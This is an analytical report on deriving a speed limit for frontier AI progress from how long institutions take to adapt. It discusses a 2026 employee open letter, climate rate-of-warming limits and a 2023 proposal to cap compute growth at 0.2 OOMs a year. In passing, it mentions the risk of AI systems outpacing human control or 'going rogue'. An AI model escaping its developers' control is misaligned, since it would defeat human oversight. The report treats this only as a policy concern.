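# Setting a target rate of AI progress from how long institutions take to adapt

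## Why an adaptation time is not yet a speed limit

In AI policy, pacing means holding the growth of the most advanced AI systems' capabilities to a chosen speed. One common argument for it is that institutions adapt slowly. Legislatures take years to pass laws, courts take years to settle what the laws mean, workers retrain slowly, and security teams need time to fix the vulnerabilities that a new system can find. If AI improves faster than these institutions adjust, society ends up relying on rules and defences made for weaker systems. It seems, then, that governments could use the time institutions need to decide how fast AI should improve. To do that, they would have to turn a finding such as "this legislature needs five years" into a number they could hold an AI company to.

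The question became pressing on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated AI development, AI systems do the research and engineering that produce their successors. The signatories wrote that their companies could be close to this, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

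The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signature list saved on the first day, counted 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They are a small share of the companies' staff (about 4 percent across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on a rough count from LinkedIn), but they include many of the people in charge: Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the letter officially, in statements reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI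 believes that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and Anthropic wants the tools for pacing "so society can prepare". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter did not specify a pace. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that it did not ask any company to slow down at the time, and thezvi counts this among its strengths because people could sign without agreeing on whether a slowdown was due or how large it should be. The drawback is that the letter leaves its central word, "pacing", undefined. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, call the word vague and ask whether it would cover, for example,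 AI research above a certain speed or research on particular kinds of capability. Other 2026 proposals do give a figure, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one, and an international slowdown called Plan A.

### Adaptation is one ground among several

Some of the letter's supporters want institutions to have time to adapt. According to Axios, Altman said on a podcast that AI development might need pacing to leave time "for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, wrote beside her signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that AI may progress far more quickly than societies and states can adapt.

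Others want time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. They disagree about how long a scientific problem will take, which has little to do with the speed of parliaments. Even the lawmakers behind several state AI laws focused on control, though the adaptation argument is partly about their own slowness. New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns of what is at risk if researchers cannot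 reliably stop their models from going rogue.

Fist and Khan mention another reason to slow AI progress, the concentration of power. Companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and the faster AI improves, the further ahead of everyone else that delay puts them. Amodei also wants more time for public deliberation, a reason closer to adaptation.

These grounds can call for different speeds. A pace that gives a legislature time to act might still be far too fast for alignment researchers, while in a field where the science is settled and the law is not, the legislature might need the slower pace. Anyone who accepts both grounds has to take the slower rate. If the alignment problem calls for a full stop until researchers solve it, any rate based on how long institutions take to adapt would be too fast. So adaptation times give at most an upper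 limit on the pace of progress, since a pace that institutions can keep up with could still be unsafe.

### The missing quantity

Politics is slow compared with AI. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a full day to say hello to another tree, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes his remark that legislation "moves very slowly". An *adaptation lag* is the time a given institution takes to adjust to a change in technology. It is measured in years, whereas a speed limit is measured in change per year. Deriving a speed limit from a lag therefore also requires specifying how much unabsorbed change is acceptable at any one moment.

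An adaptation time sets a speed limit only once someone has decided how large a gap between the technology and the law is acceptable. Suppose that a legislature needs five years to catch up with whatever AI can do today. A person who accepts no gap must conclude that AI should stop improving, because every improvement opens a gap that lasts five years. Another person may agree about the five years but accept a gap of any size, and so can let AI improve at any speed. A limit of one new generation of AI every five years doesn't follow from the lag alone either, because it assumes, without giving a reason, that the acceptable gap is exactly one generation instead of three, or a half.

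The stock of change that has happened but to which institutions have not yet adjusted is the *adaptation deficit*. The largest deficit that people judge acceptable is the *tolerated deficit*. The *tolerable rate* is the fastest pace of change at which the deficit stays within that limit. In the simplest case, where AI improves steadily and the lag is fixed, the three fit together like this:

tolerable rate = tolerated deficit ÷ adaptation lag

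An adaptation time does not set a speed limit by itself. An institution running five years behind has yet to absorb the last five years of progress, so the limit also depends on how large a deficit is tolerable. If that deficit is three doublings, the tolerable rate is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months.

If the length of task an AI can complete is what doubles, three doublings would leave the legislature in the example with laws suited to systems that handle one-hour tasks while the systems in use handle eight-hour ones. Setting the tolerated deficit requires estimating how much harm a gap of that size does and how much of it people can repair afterwards. It also requires a value judgement about how much harm is worth accepting for faster progress, which measuring institutions cannot settle.

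It also matters just as much as the lag. The table gives the shortest permissible time between doublings for a few combinations.

| Adaptation lag | Tolerated deficit: 1 doubling | 3 doublings | 6 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 24 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 5 years | 60 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| 10 years | 120 months | 40 months | 20 months |

A ten-year lag with a tolerated deficit of six doublings allows one doubling every 20 months, and so does a five-year lag with a tolerated deficit of three. Doubling the tolerated deficit has the same effect as halving the lag, so a loose guess about how far behind legislatures may safely fall can make the speed limit wrong even if the estimate of their lag is careful.

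The same relation also gives the deficit implied by an observed pace. Fist and Khan cite January 2026 measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showing that the length of software task AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, task length would double between eight and nine times in five years, so an institution with a five-year lag would be adjusted to systems that handle tasks roughly 1/380 as long as those current systems can complete. To keep its deficit to three doublings, it would have to adjust within 21 months. The pace may be higher now. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, although Fist and Khan note that an independent index by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

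### From the simple relation to a usable rule

The formula assumes one institution, one fixed lag, one measure of progress and a steady pace. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and most of the work of setting a target rate is replacing them with better ones. The task has eight steps, each of which requires a choice.

1. Choosing a unit. The deficit and the rate need a common measure of AI progress. One candidate is training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Its growth is usually given in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs), or tenfold increases; 0.2 OOMs a year is growth of 58 percent a year. *Effective compute* adjusts this figure upward for improvements in algorithms, since a better algorithm gets more out of the same computation. A third candidate is the measure in METR's data, the *time horizon*: the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person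 needs for it, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Compute is easier to count, but the time horizon is probably closer to what institutions have to cope with, and the choice is largely between those two advantages.

2. Correcting the historical lags. Most evidence on how long institutions take comes from technologies that changed more slowly than AI. A legislature that spent ten years on one of those might act in three under pressure. The *responsiveness of the lag* is how much an adaptation lag shortens when change comes faster. Whoever sets the pace must decide how much shortening to count on, and a generous assumption can make almost any speed look tolerable.

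3. Combining the lags. Some adjustments have to wait for others: a court cannot interpret a statute that the legislature has not passed. Others can go on side by side. There is also a difference between *latency*, how long one change takes to pass through an institution, and *throughput*, how many changes the institution can process per year. A regulator that needs two years for each rule can still finish five a year if it works on ten at once. The decision here is which adjustments to treat as a sequence, and whether the trouble is slow handling or a growing queue.

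4. Finding the institution that sets the limit. This is the *binding constraint*, the institution whose adjustment limits the tolerable rate, so that speeding up any other would not raise it. To find it, someone must first draw up the list of institutions that have to keep up at all. Leaving the slowest one off the list raises the permitted speed at once, so the list is likely to be contested.

5. Tracking what is left unadapted. Institutions are already behind, so part of the tolerated deficit may be used up before any limit takes effect. This step requires a figure for the tolerated deficit and a decision about who has the authority to set it. It also requires a policy on the backlog, since the people in charge could let it stand or slow AI further until institutions have worked it off.

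6. Handling uneven progress. AI does not improve at one speed in every field, and defences do not either. Fist and Khan observe that in cybersecurity, defenders with early access to a new model can find and patch weaknesses before attackers get the same capability, while in biology this kind of advance patching looks much harder. A single limit for all of AI would have to suit the worst-prepared field or accept that it will be overrun. Separate limits avoid that dilemma, but only if regulators can slow one capability without slowing the rest.

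7. Weighing the cost of delay. A slower pace postpones benefits as well as harms. Amodei, while arguing for a slowdown, mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Axios adds the fear among US companies and officials that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. So the tolerated deficit cannot be set by looking at harm from unadapted change alone, and the choice is how much benefit to give up for a smaller gap.

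8. Writing the rule. A *pacing rule* is a stated limit on AI progress, with its unit, its number, its measurement and the conditions for changing it. The last of these needs as much thought as the number, because lags will turn out longer or shorter than expected. The drafters must also decide what happens to the hardware. If the rule restricts training while companies go on buying chips, a *compute overhang* builds up: computing power that exists but that nobody is using for frontier training. Should the limit then fail, through repeal or cheating, companies could put all of it to work at once, and institutions would face in a few months the change that the rule had meant to spread over years.

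## An earlier conversion: how fast the climate may warm if ecosystems are to adapt

Climate researchers have already tried to derive a limit on the rate of warming from how long ecosystems take to adapt. In Article 2 of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments set the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. They also agreed to do so within a "time frame sufficient to allow ecosystems to adapt naturally to climate change", without threatening food production or sustainable economic development. The treaty therefore calls for limits on both how far and how fast the climate changes, but gives no number for either. *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, by Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, points out that science alone cannot supply the numbers, because someone has to decide what natural adaptation means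 and how much time is sufficient.

During the 1990s, researchers proposed several maximum rates of warming and worked out how much carbon dioxide each would allow. Governments then adopted a target for the temperature level but set no target for the rate.

### The proposed limits

The proposal to limit warming to 0.1°C per decade is older than the treaty. It appeared in *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990), a report for the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which was a forerunner of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that reviews climate science for governments. Contributors to the report agreed on its targets at a three-day workshop in Rotterdam and recommended that governments act on them at once and revise them periodically. Vellinga and Swart repeated the limit in 1991. *Another reason for concern* (Leemans and Eickhout,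 2004), a study of how warming affects ecosystems, called the 0.1°C figure arbitrary.

The German Advisory Council on Global Change's *Scenario for the derivation of global CO2-reduction targets and implementation strategies* (1995) allowed twice that speed, 0.2°C per decade. The council, a group of natural and social scientists who advise the German government, wrote the statement for the treaty's first conference. Three years later Swart and colleagues concluded that most forests could keep up with only 0.05°C per decade.

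| Maximum warming per decade | Proposed by | Main concern | Time for 2°C of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05°C | Swart and colleagues, 1998 | Most forests | 400 years |
| 0.1°C | Rijsberman and Swart | Natural systems | 200 years |
| 0.2°C | German Advisory Council on Global Change | The cost of climate damage | 100 years |

The German council based its figure on how much climate damage a society could afford, not on what ecosystems can stand, so the fourfold spread is not simply a disagreement about ecosystems. Petschel-Held and colleagues, one of whom had done the council's calculation, explain that the planet would warm by about 0.2°C per decade if carbon dioxide doubled over a century and the climate responded weakly. Existing estimates put the damage from a doubling at about 2 percent of GDP, but they left out droughts, floods and storms, so the researchers argued that the real figure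 was more like 4 to 5 percent. They considered this the most a society could bear, because in the early 1990s West Germany had been transferring about that share of its GDP to East Germany every year and had nearly exhausted its finances.

So the council's limit on the rate of warming, though meant to satisfy a treaty clause about ecosystems, came from the public finances of German reunification. This is easy to miss in later accounts. The IPCC's *Tolerable Windows and Safe Landing Approaches* (2001) attributes both of the council's limits to evidence from the Earth's history, but only the temperature ceiling was based on that evidence.

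The figures of 0.05°C and 0.2°C can both be right, because the first is based on how fast most forests can adapt and the second on how much damage an economy can pay for. In the terms used earlier, they assume different tolerated deficits. Anyone who believed Swart and colleagues and still chose 0.2°C was accepting that the climate would move four times as fast as most forests could. Even 0.05°C would leave some forests behind, since it is a limit for most forests, not all. Leemans and Eickhout found large differences between regions, and considerable effects on many species even from small increases in temperature. They concluded that between 1°C and 2°C of warming, most species, ecosystems and landscapes would be affected and their capacity to adapt would become limited. Setting a single global rate therefore involves choosing which ecosystems to give up.

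### Working backwards from the limit to emissions

Climate researchers usually start with an emissions scenario and calculate how the climate responds. The German council did the reverse with the *tolerable windows approach*, in which people first say which climates they would accept, and researchers then calculate which emissions would keep the climate within those bounds.

The council's window had a ceiling on temperature as well as on its rate of change. For the ceiling, it took the warmest global average of the recent interglacial periods, 16.1°C, and added half a degree. The result, 16.6°C, is 2°C above the pre-industrial average. The planet could warm by 0.2°C per decade until it came within one degree of this ceiling. After that the permitted rate fell, on the assumption that adapting gets harder as temperatures rise:

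permitted rate (°C per decade) = 0.2 × √(16.6 − current temperature)

For example, the limit would be 0.1°C per decade when the temperature was a quarter of a degree below the ceiling, and warming would have to stop once it reached the ceiling.

The next step requires a model that connects emissions to temperature. Petschel-Held and colleagues used three equations. The first adds up emissions over time, and the second works out how much of the carbon stays in the air. The third gives the speed of warming in °C per year, where C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million and T is the temperature:

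warming rate = 0.087 × ln(C ÷ 290) − 0.017 × (T − 14.6)

The first term is the warming effect of carbon dioxide above its pre-industrial level of 290 parts per million. The second is an effect that slows warming and grows as the planet gets hotter. With the model's starting values for 1995 (360 parts per million and 15.3°C), the equation gives a warming rate of 0.07°C per decade. The same equation gives the limit of 0.2°C per decade at about 418 parts per million, which is 58 parts per million, or roughly 125 billion tonnes of carbon, above the 1995 level.

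The last step is to find the emissions path that uses as much fossil fuel as possible without leaving the window. Mathematically, the best strategy is to emit as fast as possible until warming reaches the limit, and then to stay at the limit. In the model, this means releasing the whole 125 billion tonnes at once. Emissions then rise slowly to 8.5 billion tonnes a year in 2010 and fall by a quarter the year after, when the temperature comes within a degree of the ceiling. No economy could follow such a path, so the researchers required emissions to change smoothly. The path the council recommended had a short transition from 2000, followed by cuts of 0.91 percent a year until 2155.

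The temperature ceiling limits total emissions after 1995 to about 1,550 billion tonnes of carbon, however slowly people emit it, while the rate limit affects the timing. On the smooth path, people could emit about 370 billion tonnes by 2050 and 585 billion by 2100. The German Advisory Council on Global Change noted that emissions could also continue as usual for another 25 years, but the cuts required after that would be far beyond any conceivable technology. It called the exercise a thought experiment, which seems fair because the model had only three equations and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

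A later version included other gases and limited how fast emissions could be cut. According to the IPCC, it assumed that cuts of more than 4 percent a year would be economically too painful. The calculation then produces a corridor of permitted emissions instead of one path. Staying inside the corridor at first isn't enough to stay within the limits, because emissions that followed its upper edge for the first few decades would then have to fall at the maximum rate for many decades more. The corridor was also much narrower if action was delayed and emissions followed their expected course until 2010. If no corridor exists, people have to accept either more climate change or more expensive cuts.

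The IPCC also describes a related method, the safe landing approach, in which researchers tested limits of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20°C per decade. Even the strictest limit was twice the rate that Swart and colleagues thought most forests could keep up with.

### What the limit would have cost

Yohe (1997), in *Uncertainty, short-term hedging and the tolerable window approach*, took the German window as given and estimated the cost of staying inside it. On a middle path for emissions, with no climate policy, warming would peak at 0.223°C per decade, slightly above the window's maximum rate. Staying inside the window would still cost $17.4 trillion in discounted 1990 dollars. With the same maximum rate but a temperature ceiling one degree higher, the cost would be $2.25 trillion.

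Yohe then allowed for uncertainty about future emissions and about which window governments would eventually choose. Aiming for the strict window was justified only if governments were likely enough to choose it. At the lowest probability that met this condition, the expected cost was over $21 trillion, close to the world's GDP in 1990. Yohe attributed this cost to the rate limit, since warming would reach that limit long before it reached the ceiling.

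The maximum rate of 0.2°C probably explains less of the cost than that interpretation implies. Both windows have the same maximum rate, yet one costs nearly eight times as much as the other on the middle path. Most of the extra cost must arise because the more expensive window has a lower ceiling and its permitted rate starts to fall earlier. Yohe also warned against trusting models of this kind beyond one or two significant figures.

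The estimates are more useful for what they suggest about timing. A temperature ceiling that lies decades away lets governments put off expensive cuts, and a rate limit leaves them less room to do so. But waiting can also be expensive. If governments prepared for the larger window and later had to switch to the strict one, Yohe's expected cost rose from $83.8 trillion to $101.7 trillion. Preparing for the strict window and later relaxing it added only about $0.2 trillion to a cost of $14.8 trillion.

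### The speed at which a population can no longer keep up

The council had to decide how much damage was too much. In one case from evolutionary biology, the limit follows from the theory. Lynch and Lande derived it in 1993 for a population whose environment changes steadily, Bürger and Lynch extended it in 1995, and Chevin, Lande and Mace restated it in 2010 for warming and other environmental change.

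Take a trait such as the date on which a plant flowers. There is a best date for the current climate, and warming moves it by a constant amount each generation. Plants that flower near the best date leave more offspring, so natural selection pulls the population's average towards it. The pull gets stronger as the gap widens:

shift in the average per generation = (G ÷ V) × gap

Here G is the part of the trait's variance that offspring inherit, and V describes how well the environment tolerates departures from the best flowering date. When V is large, flowering on the wrong date does little harm, so selection is weak.

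At first the average moves more slowly than the best date, and the gap grows. As it grows the average speeds up, until the two move at the same speed and the gap stays constant. If the best date moves by k each generation, that happens when

steady gap = k × (V ÷ G)

Biologists call this gap a lag, but it is a distance rather than a time, so it corresponds to the adaptation deficit in this report. The adaptation lag is V ÷ G, measured in generations.

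A population can live with a steady gap as long as enough offspring survive. Its growth rate per generation is

growth = r − gap² ÷ (2V)

where r is the growth rate with no gap. Growth falls to zero when the gap reaches √(2rV). Dividing this largest survivable gap by the adaptation lag gives the *critical rate of environmental change*:

critical rate = √(2rV) ÷ (V ÷ G) = G × √(2r ÷ V)

The earlier formula applies here too: tolerable rate = tolerated deficit ÷ adaptation lag. But nobody has to choose the tolerated deficit in this case, because beyond a certain deficit the population shrinks, and the population dies out if the change continues at that pace.

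This example uses invented but plausible numbers. With the trait measured in standard deviations, G is 0.4, V is 20 and r is 0.1, so a well-adapted population grows by about 10 percent per generation. The adaptation lag is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50 generations, and the largest survivable gap is √(2 × 0.1 × 20) = 2 standard deviations. The critical rate is therefore 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 standard deviations per generation. If each degree of warming moves the best flowering date by half a standard deviation, the population can survive up to 0.08°C of warming per generation. That is 0.16°C per decade for a plant with a five-year generation and 0.04°C per decade for a tree with a 20-year generation.

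If the climate warms at half the critical rate, the plant settles one standard deviation behind and its growth rate falls from 10 to 7.5 percent. At twice the critical rate it will eventually die out, but starting with no gap, it takes about 34 generations, or 170 years, to fall two standard deviations behind. Until then the population is still growing, so plant counts alone would not show that the climate was changing too fast.

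Bürger and Lynch's extension lowers the limit. A finite population loses some of its heritable variation by chance, and chance events can wipe out a small population, so real populations may die out at rates that the simple formula would allow. Chevin, Lande and Mace included the ability of individual organisms to adjust within their lifetimes, which raises the limit. If the plants could make half of the required change in flowering date by responding to warmer springs, the critical rate in the example would double to 0.32°C per decade.

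This theory explains why a speed limit can exist. It doesn't give a limit for the whole planet, because that depends on quantities that differ between species and that biologists have measured for few of them. The theory also deals with one population at a time, while Article 2 is about ecosystems.

### Why governments chose a level

In June 1996 the environment ministers of the European Union agreed that global average temperature should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level. According to DeSmog (2022), this was the 2°C target's first appearance in politics. The ministers also named a matching carbon dioxide concentration, 550 parts per million, but the famous passage of their agreement gives no limit on the rate of warming. Some technical work continued to use a rate limit for a while. A draft of the European Environment Agency's *Global and European temperature* (2005)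 compared warming with both the 2°C target and a "proposed target" of 0.2°C per decade.

Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues give reasons for preferring a level over a rate in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, though they wrote almost two decades after the ministers had chosen a level. They argue that a target should be clearly connected to what people want to achieve and easy to explain. Scientists should also be able to measure it accurately and understand how human action changes it. Global temperature does well on all of these criteria. It also rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so a temperature limit translates into a carbon budget. A rate is harder to use because natural fluctuations strongly affect it over short periods.

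This argument is about measurement and applies much less to a limit on the trend over several decades. Knutti and colleagues themselves say that such a limit has received little attention, perhaps without good reason. The rate of warming can also be controlled, since Bowerman (2011) found that total emissions determine how far the planet warms, while the highest annual emissions determine how fast. The choice of 2°C had no firmer basis than the choice of a rate. Knutti and colleagues call the 2°C target a political consensus that no scientific assessment had defended as safe.

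A target level of warming also leaves out part of Article 2's objective, because it doesn't limit how fast the warming happens. Two degrees of warming meets a two-degree target whether it takes 50 years or 200, but the effects on a forest are very different. Some systems that could survive the final level may pass a tipping point if change comes too quickly. In 2009 Kallbekken and colleagues argued for restoring a limit on the rate, by limiting total carbon dioxide emissions over the next few decades as well as over the long run. A limit on the rate would also cover pollutants such as methane, which warm the planet strongly but don't stay in the air for long.

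O'Neill and colleagues had proposed a way around the measurement problem in 2006, by converting the rate into a milestone, a greenhouse gas concentration for 2050. About 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent would keep warming to 0.1°C per decade, and 550 would keep it to 0.2°C. Governments could check this milestone without estimating a trend from a few years of noisy temperatures.

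The target that governments did adopt, 2°C, was easy to state and spread widely, and a 2023 proposal to limit AI training compute later took it as a model. The target's effect on emissions is less clear. *Governing by targets* (Morseletto, Biermann and Pattberg, 2016) found that it became largely symbolic once the United Nations had endorsed it, with no shared programme of binding cuts behind it. A rate limit might have ended the same way, so this history is better evidence of which targets governments find easy to accept than of which ones work.

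### How fast the planet is warming now

The most recent estimates put the rate of warming above all three proposed limits. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) estimates that people caused warming of 0.27°C per decade between 2016 and 2025, with a likely range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) removed the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the temperature record and found that warming had sped up (*Global warming has accelerated significantly*). *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (Tandon, 2026) gives their figures as 0.35°C per decade since 2015 and about 0.2°C before that. RealClimate (2026), a website run by climate scientists, more cautiously reports "some evidence for acceleration".

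The estimates also show how hard a rate limit would be to enforce. Between the decades 2010–2019 and 2016–2025, the observed trend fell from 0.37 to 0.30°C per decade, so a regulator using it would have reported that warming had slowed by about a fifth. But over the same period, the rate of human-caused warming rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.27°C per decade, according to Forster.

Counting only human-caused warming removes most of the noise, but compliance then depends on how that warming is calculated. The IPCC originally put human-caused warming for 2010–2019 at 0.2°C per decade, which would have met the German limit exactly. Forster's calculation for the same ten years, with newer data and methods, gives 0.26°C, nearly a third over the limit. A rule based on a rate therefore has to specify the period, the method of calculation, and what happens when a better method changes the result for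 past years.

### What carries over to institutions

The basic arithmetic applies to institutions as well as populations, and the long delay before harm appears may too. In the example, a population kept growing for 170 years while the climate changed at twice the speed the population could survive. The fact that institutions still seem to cope with the current pace of AI is therefore weak evidence that they could cope with it indefinitely.

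Most institutions have no equivalent of the largest survivable gap. A population that falls too far behind dies out, but a court that does so keeps deciding cases under old law. The harm to people outside the court builds gradually, with no obvious point at which it becomes too much. Anyone who sets a pace for AI therefore has to decide how much damage is bearable, as the German council did. The council based its answer on the nearest comparison it could find.

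Calculating backwards is also harder for AI. The council could convert a warming rate into a quantity of carbon because the physics connecting them was already known well enough to write as three equations. The AI calculation would need a similar model of how, for example, a given growth in training compute changes what AI systems can do, and how many laws become outdated as a result.

Under Article 2, ecosystems should be able to adapt "naturally", which seems to rule out relying on human help, such as planting trees further north. There is no reason to put the same condition on regulators. A government can hire more inspectors or give an agency the power to act without a new law, and so raise the tolerable rate of AI progress without accepting a larger deficit.

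## The 2023 proposal to limit the growth of training compute to 58 percent a year

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Cleo Nardo (2023) proposed in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* that humanity keep the growth of AI training compute below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or 58 percent, a year until 2050. The compute used in the largest training run could then double at most every 18 months. Nardo put the actual growth rate at 0.5 OOMs a year, which would make training runs 100,000 times larger in a decade. The same growth would take 25 years under the target.

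Nardo wanted an equivalent of the 2°C climate target, a single number that people could support for different reasons and pursue through different policies. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* therefore proposed no policy and gave no specific justification for the number. The analogy is loose because 2°C is a level and 0.2 OOMs a year is a rate. One reader pointed out in the comments that climate targets don't include a fixed temperature rise per decade. Climate researchers had proposed one in the 1990s, but governments left it out of their targets.

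### The yearly caps and the date for GPT-4

A growth limit needs a starting point. Nardo chose 10²⁴ arithmetic operations on 1 January 2022, the approximate size of a leading training run that year. The cap for any later date follows from

log₁₀(cap) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The cap allows each model 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 2023, 6.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026, 10²⁶ in 2032 and 4 × 10²⁹ in 2050. A regulator would only have to compare each model with the cap for its year, which would avoid the problem of noisy trends.

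Nardo suggested counting the *effective training footprint*, a version of effective compute. A fine-tuned model inherits the footprint of the model it started from, and the footprint of a system that combines several models is the sum of theirs. If a new algorithm lets developers reach the same performance with a third of the computation, the footprint of any model that uses the algorithm is three times the model's actual computation. Nardo kept this definition out of the target so that later consultations could change it.

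By Nardo's calculation, OpenAI would have had to hold GPT-4 back until 29 March 2029, six years after its actual release. Taking 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations as the estimate for GPT-4, the formula gives

2022 + (log₁₀(2.8 × 10²⁵) − 24) ÷ 0.2 = 2022 + 1.447 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2029.24

The arithmetic behind the March 2029 date is right, but the date is much less exact than it looks. Nardo's table has one cap for each year, and the cap for 2029 is only 2.5 × 10²⁵, so a regulator following the table would have made OpenAI wait until January 2030. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which would move the date to August 2028. The calculation also leaves out improvements in algorithms, which the footprint is supposed to include. If OpenAI's methods were twice as efficient as those of January 2022, the footprint would double and the date would move to September 2030.

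The starting point accounts for part of the delay. Even if compute had grown by 0.5 OOMs a year from 10²⁴ operations, it would not have reached Nardo's figure for GPT-4 until November 2024, so OpenAI was about 20 months ahead of that trend. Nardo deliberately chose a starting date in the past. If the cap started from the models that existed when governments reached an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to stall. At the growth rate Nardo assumed, each year of stalling would double every later cap.

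One commenter thought that a cap below GPT-4 was far less likely to be adopted, because everyone who had not already built such a model would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Nardo answered that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though some countries already had the bomb. The commenter replied that those countries could threaten the rest, whereas OpenAI could not use GPT-4 to enforce a monopoly. Nardo finally said that the proposal was a target, not a treaty, which is fair but doesn't explain how anyone would get companies to meet it.

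### The argument from an adaptive limit

The first post mentioned adaptation only in its closing line, where Nardo wrote that society needs five to ten years to adjust to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT. A second post, on 4 April, gave the full argument:

1. There is an "adaptive limit", a maximum rate at which the economy can adapt to new technology.
2. Progress beyond this limit generally brings no social or economic benefit.
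3. It does bring serious risks and costs, including unemployment, fraud and possibly human extinction.
4. AI is already progressing faster than the limit.
5. People should therefore slow it down.

The reasoning behind the first step is that economies adjust through prices, contracts and job changes, which all take time. When ChatGPT makes office workers more productive, their employers can offer more at lower prices, competitors cut theirs, and new businesses become profitable. After some years the economy settles into a new equilibrium, in which people are richer and have more leisure. Nardo's evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-4 appeared about three months after ChatGPT, when the economy had barely begun to adjust.

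The estimate of five to ten years came from a short list of durations, which Nardo called a rough intuition:

| Process | Nardo's estimate |
|---|---|
| A university education | 3–6 years |
| Time between job changes | 5–10 years |
| Re-election of politicians | 5–10 years |
| Survival of a company unsuited to the economy | 5–10 years |
| A big government project | 2–10 years |

None of these is an adaptation lag in the sense used here. The length of a degree shows how long a student may be stuck with a subject chosen before ChatGPT existed, but a university could change its courses sooner or much later. Elections happen on a schedule whether or not the winners pass a law about AI. The list makes it plausible that adjustment takes years instead of weeks, and Nardo needed little more than that to argue that three months was too short, but the list is weak support for any particular number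 of years.

The second step has a different problem. Nardo observed that the standard economic case for new technology applies near equilibrium and does not cover an economy far from it. But this does not show that the benefit is zero. Nardo also argued that OpenAI could have released GPT-4 between 2028 and 2033 with the same benefits, because automation is held back by how slowly companies replace employees, not by the quality of the chatbot. That may well be true of a large company reorganising its staff, but it is much less convincing for someone who can start using a better model the day it is released and get more work done.

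### From five to ten years to 0.2 OOMs a year

If institutions do take the estimated five to ten years to adapt, Nardo's target of 0.2 OOMs a year would leave them 10 to 100 times behind, because training runs would grow tenfold in five years and a hundredfold in ten. Nardo does not explain why society can absorb a gap of that size. With the same lags, growth of 0.5 OOMs a year would leave institutions between about 300 and 100,000 times behind. That sounds like too much, but the argument provides no way to show that it is.

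The number came separately from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI. He had suggested it to Nardo, who noted that the compute used in training runs grew at this rate before AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Returning to that pace has some appeal because AI caused few institutions any trouble at the time, but that was probably because few people used it. A legislature has much less to adapt to when compute grows by 58 percent for a system that hardly anyone uses than for one that does office work.

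The lags would imply a rate close to Nardo's target if society could also tolerate being one model generation behind, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a difference of about 1.8 OOMs. The tolerable rate would then be 1.8 ÷ 10 = 0.18 OOMs a year with a ten-year lag and 1.8 ÷ 5 = 0.36 with a five-year lag, which puts Nardo's target near the cautious end of the range. But Nardo's own example was a smaller step, from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to GPT-4, and using that step as the tolerated gap would give a lower rate.

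### Whether each model needs its own five to ten years

Several people who commented on the April post thought that society could adapt to both models at once. One wrote that the economic effects of GPT-4 would unfold over the same years as those of ChatGPT, and that companies would avoid spending money on procedures built around the weaker model. Others compared this with developing countries that adopted mobile phones without first building landlines. A company that took up language models in 2024 was not going to install GPT-2 and GPT-3 before GPT-4.

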